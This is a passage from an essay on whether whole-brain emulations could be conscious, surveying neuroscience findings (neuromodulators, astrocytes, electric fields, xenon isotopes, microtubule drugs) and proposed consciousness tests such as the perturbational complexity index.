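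An older experiment on lobsters shows a more drastic change. About 30 neurons in the lobster's stomach ganglion, together with some nearby neurons, produce separate rhythms for different parts of the gut. In 1991 Pierre Meyrand, John Simmers and Maurice Moulins reported that activity in a pair of modulatory neurons breaks up these rhythms and brings neurons from the separate circuits into a single new rhythm, which seems to produce swallowing. A wiring map would show the same synapses before and after this change.

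A copy with only the wiring would presumably be stuck in one of these states, or in some average of them. A human copy with the same flaw might never get sleepy or change mood, and relatives would probably notice. The flaw may also be fairly easy to fix. A modeller could represent the worm's serotonin and PDF with two extra numbers that rise and fall and alter the neurons' responses. For a human brain, nobody knows how many such numbers a copy would need or how they would affect one another.

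### Astrocytes in behaviour and memory

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells that surround synapses and respond to chemicals in the brain. Several recent experiments suggest that they help control behaviour, though neuroscientists long regarded them mainly as support cells. A wiring model normally omits them.

When experimenters hold a larval zebrafish still and keep the images around it from moving as it tries to swim, it struggles for a while and then gives up. Yu Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that these failed attempts make certain neurons release noradrenaline, which gradually raises calcium levels in glial cells similar to astrocytes. Destroying some of these glial cells made the fish less likely to give up. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (2025), Alex Chen and colleagues found that the glia then release ATP, which turns into adenosine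 outside the cells, and that the adenosine acts on neurons that suppress swimming.

The glia here help cause the fish to give up after trying. Without them or a substitute, a copied fish would probably keep swimming for too long. The process also depends on ATP as a signal, which supports Cao's point that the brain uses the same molecules for energy and communication.

Katheryn Lefton and colleagues reported something similar in mice in 2025. Noradrenaline weakens certain synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and researchers had assumed that it acts on the neurons directly. But the effect remained when they removed the relevant receptors from neurons, and disappeared when they removed them from astrocytes. A modeller who connected noradrenaline straight to the synapse could still reproduce the final effect, but might get its timing or reach wrong.

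Some astrocytes seem to be specific to particular memories. In *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall* (2025), Michael Williamson and colleagues taught mice to fear a place and marked the hippocampal astrocytes that became active as they learned. When the researchers later reactivated those astrocytes in a harmless place, the mice froze as if they remembered the danger. Removing the protein NFIA from the marked astrocytes made the mice worse at recalling that memory.

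This is evidence that recall depends on more than neurons, but it doesn't show that the astrocytes store what the mouse remembers. They might just make it easier for the right neurons to become active again. If the astrocytes only help with recall, a copy might need only a general model of how they behave. But if they hold information specific to each memory, a scan that recorded only synapses would miss part of what the person remembers.

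All these experiments remove or activate a process in a brain that depends on it. They show that the process matters in the living animal, but not whether a model could replace its effect with a simple rule. Answering that would require the measurements of closure that Rosas and colleagues describe.

### Electric fields between neurons

Neurons also affect one another through the electric fields they produce, an effect called ephaptic coupling. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Costas Anastassiou, Rodrigo Perin and colleagues used up to 12 electrodes to apply and record fields in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage in a neuron's cell body by less than half a millivolt, whereas the model fly neuron needs a rise of seven millivolts to fire.

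A push this small can't make a resting neuron fire, but it can affect when an active one does. Active neurons tended to fire in step with the field, especially when it changed slowly, at fewer than eight cycles per second. Leaving fields out of a copy therefore probably wouldn't silence it, but might make its neurons less synchronised.

Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019. They studied slow waves of activity that travel through slices of mouse hippocampus at about a tenth of a metre per second. The waves continued when they blocked synapses. The waves even crossed a complete cut in the tissue, where no neuron could carry a signal, if the two pieces lay very close together. Applying a weak electric field from outside could stop the waves, which suggests that the tissue's own field was spreading them.

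Brain slices in a dish lack their normal inputs, so neither experiment shows how much fields matter in a person who is awake. Both experiments do show that a model without fields omits a real cause of neural activity. Calculating the field in software might correct the timing, but it would not satisfy McFadden.

### What neuroscientists expect

An upload made from a preserved brain would also depend on whether memories survive in the brain's structure after all activity stops. There is good evidence that some do. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or soon after training, but do not affect recall if given six or more days later. This suggests that a stable physical structure holds the memory by then.

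Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie's *What are memories made of?* (2025) surveyed neuroscientists about this. Between August and October 2024, the survey received 312 responses, 33 from specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 from people listed in the booklets of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group replied, so the results may not represent the whole field.

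In the survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular details. But only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static record of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. Many thought a reader would also need recordings of changing neural activity (46.5%) or information about the animal's experiences (43%). Far fewer chose chemical and electrical gradients (15.2%). These answers are compatible, since a memory could be stored in synapses that nobody can interpret without knowing how the neurons behave.

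The respondents also estimated the chance that a perfectly preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, which suggests two camps. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Respondents then estimated how likely it was that a whole brain emulation could reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour, but not whether it would have experiences. The median estimate was 40% if the builders had a structural map of the animal's brain and recordings only from other members of its species, and 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. Many respondents evidently thought that a structural map leaves out something individual about how neurons behave, which is a problem for anyone hoping to upload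 a person whose brain was preserved without being recorded first.

The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Only 10.3% thought the chance of ever emulating a human brain was below 10%.

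## Whether anyone could tell that a copy was unconscious

Suppose that engineers eventually build a copy that talks and behaves as the person did. A test can help show whether it is conscious only if a conscious copy would be more likely to pass than an unconscious one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing beliefs in response to evidence, makes this exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | conscious) / P(pass | unconscious).

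Someone might start with even odds that a copy is conscious, and think that a conscious copy would pass a test nine times out of ten and an unconscious one three times out of ten. If the copy passes, their odds that it is conscious rise to three to one, or 75%. If they think either kind of copy would pass nine times out of ten, a pass leaves their odds even. People with different theories of consciousness will use different numbers, so the same result can persuade some of them and not others.

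### Talking to the copy

In the simplest test, friends interview the copy about shared memories and how it feels, and watch how it reacts to bad news or a burnt hand. Passing shows that the copy has the person's knowledge and manner.

Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine can think by seeing whether judges mistake it for a human in conversation. Schwitzgebel points out that such tests can be easy or hard. In an easy one, ordinary people chat for five minutes and the machine passes if it fools 30% of them. In a hard one, trained experts have an hour or more, and the machine fails if 51% of them identify it. Language models already pass easy tests, while almost any machine built differently from a brain would fail the hardest ones, even if it were conscious. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to think that some standard in between picks out the conscious machines. A copy's husband or wife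 would be a much more demanding judge than a stranger, but mainly of whether the copy resembles the person.

Researchers who study animals look for behaviour that suggests pain, such as tending a wound. This is good evidence in a crab partly because crabs haven't learned the behaviour from people who treat it as a sign of pain. A system trained on human data may have learned the usual signs of consciousness from that data, so it could produce them even if it has no experiences and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem.

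*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem. As partial remedies, it suggests that assessors examine a system's internal mechanisms, give little weight to behaviour alone, and look for several kinds of evidence that agree, since a system that imitates one kind may not imitate the others. It also cites Kristin Andrews's point that a cluster of signs from independent sources still provides some evidence even if a system could fake any one of them.

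The last remedy works badly for copies of people. Their builders want to reproduce everything the person did, so all the signs will appear together and have a single cause. Like the mimicry argument, Birch's objection applies less to a copy made from an accurate scan, unless its builders later adjusted its behaviour to satisfy the family.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed an interview that is harder to game. In their AI Consciousness Test, developers prevent an AI from learning about consciousness and then ask it questions such as whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. Humans easily understand stories about ghosts or people swapping bodies, presumably because they have experiences themselves. If an AI grasped such ideas just as easily without having heard of them, the best explanation might be that it has experiences too.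 A copy of an adult couldn't take this test, because it would remember hearing about pain, dreams and souls.

The test has a further weakness, even for the machines it was meant for. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, point out that an AI must know what survival and sadness are to understand the questions. It might then connect deletion with death, and death with sadness, without experiencing anything. Anyone who suspected the machine of talking without feeling should therefore still suspect it after it passes. They call this an audience problem, because only people who doubt the machine need the test, and they have reason to distrust its answers.

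Ned Block had reached a similar conclusion about behaviour in general. *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block 2002) uses the example of Commander Data, a *Star Trek* android whose mind works like a human's by everyday standards but whose brain is physically very different. Data's behaviour is a reason to think he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel that reason. For example, engineers might find that all his brain processes are of the kind that regulate the pituitary gland in people, which nobody experiences. Finding only that his brain is made of something else would not justify concluding that he feels nothing. Block thinks we currently have no idea what evidence would settle the question, though he allows that we might one day.

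John Searle suggested to Block that the question can be answered from the inside, since if he were the device, he would know whether he was conscious. Block replied that this doesn't make the question testable in any ordinary sense. Two proposed experiments would connect a machine to someone who is already conscious, to get closer to a test.

### Replacing part of a living brain

In the chip test that Schneider (2016) describes, surgeons substitute a microchip for a part of the brain that supports conscious experience while the patient stays awake. If part of the patient's visual field disappears, they will probably notice and say so. If they report no loss, the surgeons replace another part. Udell and Schwitzgebel describe a reversible version, in which the surgeons temporarily suppress a region while the chip performs that region's function, much like the switch that Chalmers imagined.

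Schneider thinks a pass would show that this kind of chip can support experience in the right surroundings. It wouldn't show that a machine made entirely of such chips was conscious, because the machine might be organised in the wrong way. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the chip might be faulty or badly connected. Schneider would blame the material only after engineers had tried for years to make a better chip. One reader of her proposal added that a chip could have experiences that don't belong to the patient, just as a piece of a friend's brain might.

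An unconscious chip could go undetected by sending the rest of the brain the signals the original tissue would have sent. In Udell and Schwitzgebel's example, a chip replaces a region that normally supports the experience of thirst. The patient would sincerely report still feeling thirsty whether or not they did. Schwitzgebel raised this objection against Chalmers.

Schneider considered a "sham qualia chip", designed to make patients think they were having experiences they had lost. She thought it would be difficult and expensive to make, and that we would probably know if medical researchers had made one. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that a chip designed only to do the brain region's work would have the same effect, even if nobody set out to fool the patient.

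Their main criticism resembles Schwitzgebel's point about trusting Joe. Schneider proposed the test because we can't just believe a fully replaced brain when it says it is conscious, but the test relies on what the patient says as their brain becomes more and more like that one.

Some philosophers think real introspection can't be wrong, because the experience is itself part of the judgement about it. On that view, a patient whose fully replaced brain had no experiences would only seem to introspect, and the same might be true partway through the replacement. If introspection can be wrong, the patient might be mistaken at either stage. Making each replacement small doesn't help the patient much in noticing a loss of experience, since people can find a gradual change harder to notice than a sudden one.

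This criticism seems right about chips that reproduce everything the tissue does to the rest of the brain. A chip that reproduces less could give a more interesting result. Suppose it sends every synaptic signal correctly but doesn't produce the tissue's electric field, and the patient says colours have faded. That would suggest the field affects the parts of the brain that judge experience, as McFadden would expect. A functionalist could answer that the field was always part of the brain's organisation, but the builders of an upload would still have learned not to leave the field out.

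Udell and Schwitzgebel also suggest that supporters of integrated information theory might use the test more modestly, to check how faithfully the chips reproduce the brain's internal structure. A copy made all at once might match the person's behaviour with very different circuits inside, perhaps ones in which signals travel mostly in one direction. That is harder to do when the brain is replaced piece by piece, because each chip has to work with the living tissue around it.

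### Joining a machine to half a brain

In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014), the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposed replacing an entire hemisphere of a subject's brain with a machine and asking whether the subject saw both halves of the visual field. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half. Roger Sperry studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy, and concluded that they had two independent streams of consciousness. If each hemisphere can support visual experience by itself, and the connections between them combine the two experiences, then perhaps a machine could replace one hemisphere.

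Watanabe's laboratory at the University of Tokyo has outlined how the connection might work. Surgeons would cut the three bundles of nerve fibres that join the cortex of the two hemispheres and insert a flat sheet with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the sheet, so that the device could send and receive signals through all the fibres it needed. This would be extremely difficult, since the largest bundle alone contains about 200 million fibres. The machine might begin as a partial copy of a human brain. Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, suggests starting with the wiring of a dead person's brain and then training the network until its activity resembles a living brain's.

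An ordinary visual implant sends signals into living visual cortex, so if the patient sees something, the living tissue may be producing the experience. Watanabe argues that his test avoids this problem by copying the brain's natural connections between hemispheres. The fibres connecting the early visual areas of the two hemispheres mostly carry information about a narrow strip down the middle of the visual field. The living hemisphere would therefore receive too little information to produce a detailed experience of the machine's side. If the subject saw that side in full detail, Watanabe would conclude that the machine was conscious.

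This rules out one kind of misleading pass, but the machine could still determine what the subject says. Suppose it replaces the right hemisphere of someone whose speech depends on the left. The living left hemisphere needs only the signals that the right one would have sent in order to produce the sentence "there's a red cup on my left". If the machine sends those signals, the subject will describe the cup and say that the whole scene looks normal, even if nobody is experiencing the left half of the scene.

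Watanabe wants scientists to connect the machine to their own brains and check whether they see both halves of the visual field. A scientist who did see both would presumably know it. But if a person's beliefs about their experience depend on the signals their living hemisphere receives, a scientist who saw only one half would be just as convinced of seeing both, so neither scientist could tell from their conviction which had happened.

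*Split brain* (2017) also complicates Sperry's picture, with extensive tests of two patients whose hemispheres had been divided. As in earlier studies, the patients couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could tell when something had appeared anywhere in the field and respond with either hand or in words, which suggested that their consciousness was undivided even though their perception was divided. If that is right, being able to report both halves of the field doesn't show that the two hemispheres' experiences have joined. Watanabe's subjects would at least have to compare objects across the middle of the field. Failing to do so wouldn't settle whether the machine was conscious, because if Sperry was right, it might have a stream of experience that the speaking hemisphere couldn't report.

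### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

Doctors can't interview patients who don't respond, so researchers have developed measures of consciousness that don't depend on speech. One of the best is the perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. A computer then makes a table of places and moments, with a 1 wherever the pulse clearly changed the brain's activity and a 0 everywhere else. In an awake brain, the response spreads and changes in a complicated way, while in deep sleep it is usually a simple wave that stays in one area or looks much the same everywhere.

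The index measures this by working out how well the table compresses. The computer goes through the entries in order and counts how many pieces it needs, starting a new piece whenever it can no longer copy from what came before. For example, the sequence 0101010101010101 needs only three pieces: 0, 1, and then a repetition of the pattern. The sequence 0001101001000101 is the same length but needs six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. If c is the number of pieces and L the number of entries, the index is

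PCI = c log₂L / (L × H),

where H is 1 if half the entries are 1s and smaller if the proportions are uneven. For a large table, this compares the brain's response with a random pattern of the same size and the same proportion of 1s.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people. Some were awake, dreaming, or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can produce vivid dreams. Others were in states after which people report having experienced nothing. A threshold of 0.31 separated the two groups perfectly. The team then tested 38 patients with small but definite signs of consciousness, and 36 scored above the threshold. So did 9 of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, which suggests that some people who appear unconscious may not be.

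Researchers could apply the index to an emulation by simulating the pulse as a current in the model's neurons and calculating what electrodes on the scalp would have recorded. If the model reproduces the brain's activity accurately, its table of 0s and 1s will be about as complicated as the original's, so the copy of a person who scored 0.5 would also score about 0.5. The calculation uses only the pattern of activity, which the engineers set out to reproduce, so the copy would get this score whether or not it felt anything.

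The idea for the index came partly from integrated information theory, whose supporters expect a conventional computer running an emulation to be unconscious. They would therefore have to disregard the high score of the emulation's simulated signals. They could instead disturb the computer's physical circuits and measure the response. But the threshold of 0.31 comes from human brains, and nobody could find the right threshold for computers without already knowing which computers were conscious.

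The index would still be good for finding faulty copies. If an upload talked happily about its day but scored 0.2 while supposedly awake, its internal activity would be very different from the person's. Builders might have produced such a copy by adjusting its speech without correcting the rest of the model. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the brain's organisation should then be less confident that the upload has experiences.

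Scientists sometimes develop good measures without starting from a perfect one. Schwitzgebel gives the example of the thermometer. People first relied on sensations of hot and cold, then matched these to the expansion of fluids, and eventually used the fluids to correct their sensations. Some researchers hope to study consciousness in the same way. They might begin with what healthy adults report and add other signs, such as widespread brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, or the ability to learn that one event follows another after a gap. Where the signs conflicted, researchers could use the more reliable ones to correct the others, and gradually extend the method to animals. But an accurate emulation would show all these signs because it reproduces the processes behind them, so researchers would have no conflicts to learn from.

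### Blindsight and unnoticed blindness

Some patients with brain damage show that what people do or say doesn't always match what they experience. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who said he saw nothing in much of one side of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. When asked to guess, he could still point to lights there and tell an X from an O, an ability Weiskrantz called blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that a man with damage to the visual cortex on both sides had walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, although he was not aware of seeing the obstacles.

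If these patients describe their experience correctly, people can use visual information without any visual experience. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues instead that the patients have some faint and unusual conscious vision but are reluctant to call it seeing. If he is right, their reports leave out some of what they experience.

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own disability. Some paralysed patients, for example, insist that they are raising an arm. In a rare form called Anton's syndrome, people who are blind because of brain damage say that they can see. They describe things that aren't there and blame their mistakes on poor lighting. These patients may be having vivid visual imagery, in which case they are mistaken only about where the experience comes from. If they have no visual experience at all, they are much closer to an unconscious copy, because they sincerely claim to have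 experiences that they lack.

But none of these patients behaves normally. D.B. had to be willing to guess, and people with blindsight rarely use what they detect unless somebody prompts them. People with Anton's syndrome walk into furniture. An unconscious copy would need to combine the accurate responses of blindsight with the confidence of Anton's syndrome, and do so for every sense, emotion and thought without mistakes. Nobody is known to have lost all experience while their behaviour stayed the same.

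This is a good reason to doubt that experience could disappear unnoticed from a brain when nothing replaces it, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do so from a copy. A stroke destroys everything a piece of tissue does without replacing any of it, so it causes other problems too. The builders of a copy try to replace whatever affects behaviour, and no patient has been through anything like that. It would also be hard to discover a person who had lost all experience but still behaved normally, since they would have no symptoms to take to a doctor.

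The patients do give us a reason to be cautious about the chip and hemisphere tests, because people who lose half their visual field after a stroke often fail to notice. A doctor can show them the loss by holding up an object on the blind side and asking what it is. In Watanabe's experiment, the machine would supply the right answer, so the doctor would find nothing wrong even if the subject had lost the experience without noticing.

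### Who should change their mind after a pass?

Chandaria and colleagues built a Bayesian model for estimating whether an AI system can be conscious. Users state how likely they think it is that consciousness depends on behaviour, on computation, on physical causal structure, on properties of a living organism, or on the organism's relation to its environment. They then add evidence about the system at each of these levels. The illustrative results for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and they depend as much on the choice of theory as on the interpretation of the evidence.

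We can do a simpler calculation for uploads. Let F be someone's confidence that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, and let G be their confidence that a particular copy has it. If they think the copy would be unconscious on every other theory, then

P(conscious) = F × G.

If F is 0.6 and G starts at 0.5, the probability that the copy is conscious starts at 0.3. Interviews with people who knew the original, a normal complexity score and successful chip replacements might raise G to 0.95, which would raise the probability to 0.57. Passing more tests like these could never raise the probability above 0.6.

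For a convinced functionalist, F is close to 1, so these tests could remove most of the doubt. Block and Seth should hardly change their minds, because they would expect an accurate digital copy to pass even if it was unconscious. Supporters of integrated information theory would want to examine the computer's circuits, and they would treat a unified physical structure there as much stronger evidence than anything the upload said. Persuading all of them would require evidence about F, which testing the finished copy can't provide.

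## What neuroscience would have to establish

Tests on a finished copy can't settle which theory of consciousness is right, so most of the evidence on that question has to come from living brains. Suppose a builder wants to leave out the electric fields between neurons. Before anyone could call this omission harmless, researchers would have to do four things, in this order:

1. Find out whether behaviour and memory need the fields.
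2. Find out whether experience needs them in living brains, by changing the fields while holding everything else fixed.
3. Explain why the fields matter to experience, or why they don't, well enough to apply the answer to a machine.
4. Check the explanation by letting a device without the fields take over part of a living brain for a while, and then switching back to the tissue.

The same steps apply to neuromodulators, metabolism and anything else a copy leaves out.

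### What behaviour and memory need

The first step is ordinary science that researchers already know how to begin. They block a process in an animal, see what goes wrong, and check whether a simple rule in a model can make up for the loss. By measuring closure, they would learn when they can stop adding detail to the model. For a human brain, this could take many decades.

Processes can back each other up, so testing them one at a time may not be enough. Suppose either of two chemicals is enough to keep a memory stable. Blocking either one alone does no harm, but a copy that lacks both loses the memory. A builder who wants to leave out ten processes would need ten experiments to test each one alone, another 45 to test every pair, and 1,023 in all to test every combination.

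A shortcut for testing behaviour is to run a model without any of the ten and compare it with the animal. This doesn't work for experience, because nobody can observe whether the model feels anything.

### Changing one process at a time

Anaesthetics are useful for the second step because they temporarily remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's machinery intact. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, describe a promising example. Certain large neurons in the cortex have two main parts. The lower part receives information from the senses, and the upper part receives signals the brain generates itself, such as expectations. Several anaesthetics disconnect the two parts. The neurons look the same and can still fire, but signals reaching the upper part no longer affect the rest of the cell.

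The connection between the parts of the neuron depends on a kind of receptor that artificial neural networks usually leave out. A copy whose neurons have no internal parts, like those in the fly model, couldn't represent that connection. Aru and colleagues say nobody knows whether brain models can safely ignore what happens inside neurons.

But anaesthetics have many other effects, so the disconnection might accompany unconsciousness without causing it. A better experiment would test whether restoring the connection wakes an animal that is still breathing the anaesthetic.

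If researchers changed a chemical and every neuron kept firing exactly as before, the subject's behaviour would also stay the same, so even a perfect experiment of this kind would not detect any change in experience. The second step can therefore reveal only processes that affect neural activity, and a functionalist can always say that those processes matter because of that effect. Builders of brain copies could still use the results to learn which processes they must include.

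### Xenon with and without nuclear spin

One experiment with xenon, an anaesthetic gas, came unusually close to changing only one property. Xenon atoms come in nine stable forms, or isotopes, with almost identical chemistry. Only two of the isotopes have a quantum property called nuclear spin, which makes the nucleus behave like a tiny magnet.

In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li and colleagues divided 80 male mice at random into four groups and gave each group a different isotope. Because xenon is weak, the mice also breathed 0.5% isoflurane, a stronger anaesthetic. The researchers put each mouse on its back and recorded whether it could turn over, which is the usual test of consciousness in rodents. They then estimated the concentration of xenon at which half the mice failed:

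| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration at which half the mice failed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% |

Xenon isotopes with nuclear spin required nearly 50% more gas to produce the same anaesthetic effect as isotopes without it. Li and colleagues suggested that xenon with spin may take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anaesthetic effect. If so, experience would depend on spin, a quantum property that no brain model includes.

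The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The error margins in the table overlap. The study also gives figures for xenon alone, from 70% to 105%, but the researchers calculated these rather than measured them. Each is about 4.6 times the measured value, yet its error margin is no wider, which makes the difference between the isotopes look clearer than it was in the mice.

The two isotopes with spin were also the two lightest, but mass is an unlikely explanation because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1%. Testing xenon-130 would be a simple check, because it has no spin and its mass falls between those of the two isotopes with spin.

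If the difference is real, it may be unrelated to experience. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* explains the difference through pairs of electrons with linked spins. A nearby nucleus with spin can change how such a pair behaves, and therefore which chemicals a reaction produces. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, object that there is no evidence of such pairs forming where xenon acts.

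Their own explanation starts from the fact that many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, of which living things use only one. Electrons with one direction of spin pass through these molecules more easily than electrons with the other, and Wang and Ozturk think something similar may happen to xenon nuclei. In their model, xenon has to cross a chiral barrier to reach the place where it acts. The barrier multiplies the rate at which atoms in one spin state enter by

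α = exp(ΔE/2k_BT),

and divides the rate for atoms in the other state by the same amount. ΔE is the difference in energy between the two states at the barrier, and k_BT measures the energy of random heat motion. The model reproduces the reported difference in potency, and consciousness plays no part in it. Researchers could test part of the idea without any animals by checking whether isotopes with spin dissolve differently in oil.

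The added isoflurane is another complication. Xenon and isoflurane seem to act at the same site on one of the brain's receptors, so a small amount of xenon might interfere with the isoflurane.

Above all, researchers need to repeat the experiment. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that experience arises whenever a quantum superposition forms. Although this gives them reason to welcome the result, they said that it needed replication, and planned to try the isotopes on fruit flies and on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Organoids can't turn over, so the organoid tests would show only whether spin affects neural activity.

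Two years later, Wang and Ozturk wrote that the result still needed confirming, as did Ma and Wang (2026) in *Quantum theories of consciousness*. Ma and Wang also describe an experiment that found no effect of nuclear spin. Researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in their brains, then reversed this by injecting calcium. Calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none. This counts against a theory that quantum processing happens in clusters of calcium and phosphate, but it doesn't rule out an effect of spin in xenon.

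### Drugs that act on microtubules

Penrose and Hameroff's theory implies that anaesthetics work by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules, the protein tubes inside neurons. If so, drugs that stabilise microtubules should make anaesthetics less effective.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They measured how long each rat could still right itself while breathing 4% isoflurane, first in a series of sessions without the drug and then in a series after an injection of epothilone B. The researchers taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug. Seven of the eight rats lasted longer after receiving it, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds.

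The weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came last, and rats can get used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could add at most 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days. But four rats they tested that never received epothilone B were also lasting 69 seconds longer by the end of about 70 days of sessions than at the start. After a 41-day break, these rats' times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the main group after the drug. At that rate, 16 days would add 72 seconds.

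The comparison is rough, because the four rats were older and had already been through many sessions, and the main group's times had been falling slightly before the injection. A group of similar rats on the same schedule without the drug would have made the result much easier to interpret.

Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, did use separate control groups. They gave mice one of four drugs, or salt water, for two to five weeks. They then raised the isoflurane in small steps and estimated the concentration at which half the mice could no longer right themselves:

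| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane with the drug | Isoflurane with salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Alters them indirectly | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, made the mice *easier* to anaesthetise, and so did vinblastine, which has the opposite effect on microtubules. Paclitaxel made them slightly harder to anaesthetise, as the theory predicts. Morphine, which acts mainly on other targets, made them the hardest to anaesthetise.

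Ma and Wang nevertheless write that the mouse study "broadly replicated" the rat result. *Conscious active inference II*, a paper from the laboratory that ran the rat study, describes the interaction between these drugs and isoflurane as "dramatically confirmed" in mice. Both studies did find some interaction, but the prediction was that stabilising microtubules would delay unconsciousness, and epothilone D hastened it.

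The mouse study has its own problems. The salt-water control lacked the solvents used for some of the drugs, epothilone D altered the acidity of the animals' blood, and paclitaxel and vinblastine hardly enter the brain. The mouse and rat results could also both be correct, because the studies used different species and the mice received repeated doses, whereas most of the rats received epothilone B only once.

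Even a clear success would leave the main question open. Microtubules carry materials around the neuron, and a drug that interferes with this could weaken signals between cells. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result is compatible with ordinary theories of consciousness. Someone building a brain copy would learn that microtubules affect how neurons work, and could try to include that effect in the software.

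### A contest between two theories

Another approach is to test whole theories against each other. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of one such project, run by the Cogitate consortium. The project compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, the view that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely.

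The consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, using scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, sum up the results under three questions:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
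|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Mainly towards the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal and parietal cortex | Clearly towards the back, only partly in the prefrontal cortex |
| When? | For as long as the person sees it | In a burst when it appears, which the consortium also looked for when it disappeared | Activity at the back lasted, and no prefrontal burst followed the disappearance |
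| Which areas synchronise? | Nearby areas at the back, throughout | Distant areas | No lasting synchrony at the back, some between distant areas |

The results challenged both theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive equipment can't explain the missing prefrontal burst, because the same places responded strongly when an image appeared. Supporters of the workspace theory answer that they expect a burst only if the person notices the image disappearing. The missing synchrony is a problem for integrated information theory, although that theory's prediction about location did better.

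These results give little guidance on what a copy could leave out. The experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception, so some of the activity may have represented the images without producing any experience of them. A whole brain emulation would include both the front and the back of the cortex, so a builder doesn't need to know which is more important.

The two theories disagree about whether a simulated brain would be conscious, but this experiment didn't test the parts that lead to that disagreement. Other theories also emphasise the back of the cortex, and some are compatible with functionalism. Even if integrated information theory had passed all three tests, a functionalist could have accepted every result and still expected an upload to be conscious.

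Gibbons and colleagues plan to repeat the contest in macaques and mice, where they can record from individual neurons and interfere with them. They will stimulate the prefrontal cortex of macaques electrically and silence prefrontal neurons in mice with light, then check whether they can still tell from activity further back in the brain what the animal is looking at. This should show which areas depend on which. However, the researchers assume that the animals consciously see the images, so the experiment tracks where information goes without testing whether the animals experience it.

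### Silent neurons and disabled ones

Integrated information theory also predicts that disabling a silent neuron can change experience, even though the neuron stays silent. This prediction could distinguish it from theories on which only actual firing matters.

The simplified measure φ = p log₂(p/q) shows why. Suppose a neuron responds to light in a part of the visual field that is now dark. It is certain to stay silent with its normal inputs, so p = 1. If random noise replaced those inputs, the neuron would be silent only half the time, so q = ½ and φ = 1. A disabled neuron is silent whatever its inputs are, so p and q are both 1, and φ = 0.

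To test the prediction, researchers would have someone look at a dark area, disable the neurons that would respond to light there, and check whether the person's experience of the area changes. Cortical neurons are rarely completely silent, so disabling them would also remove some stray firing.

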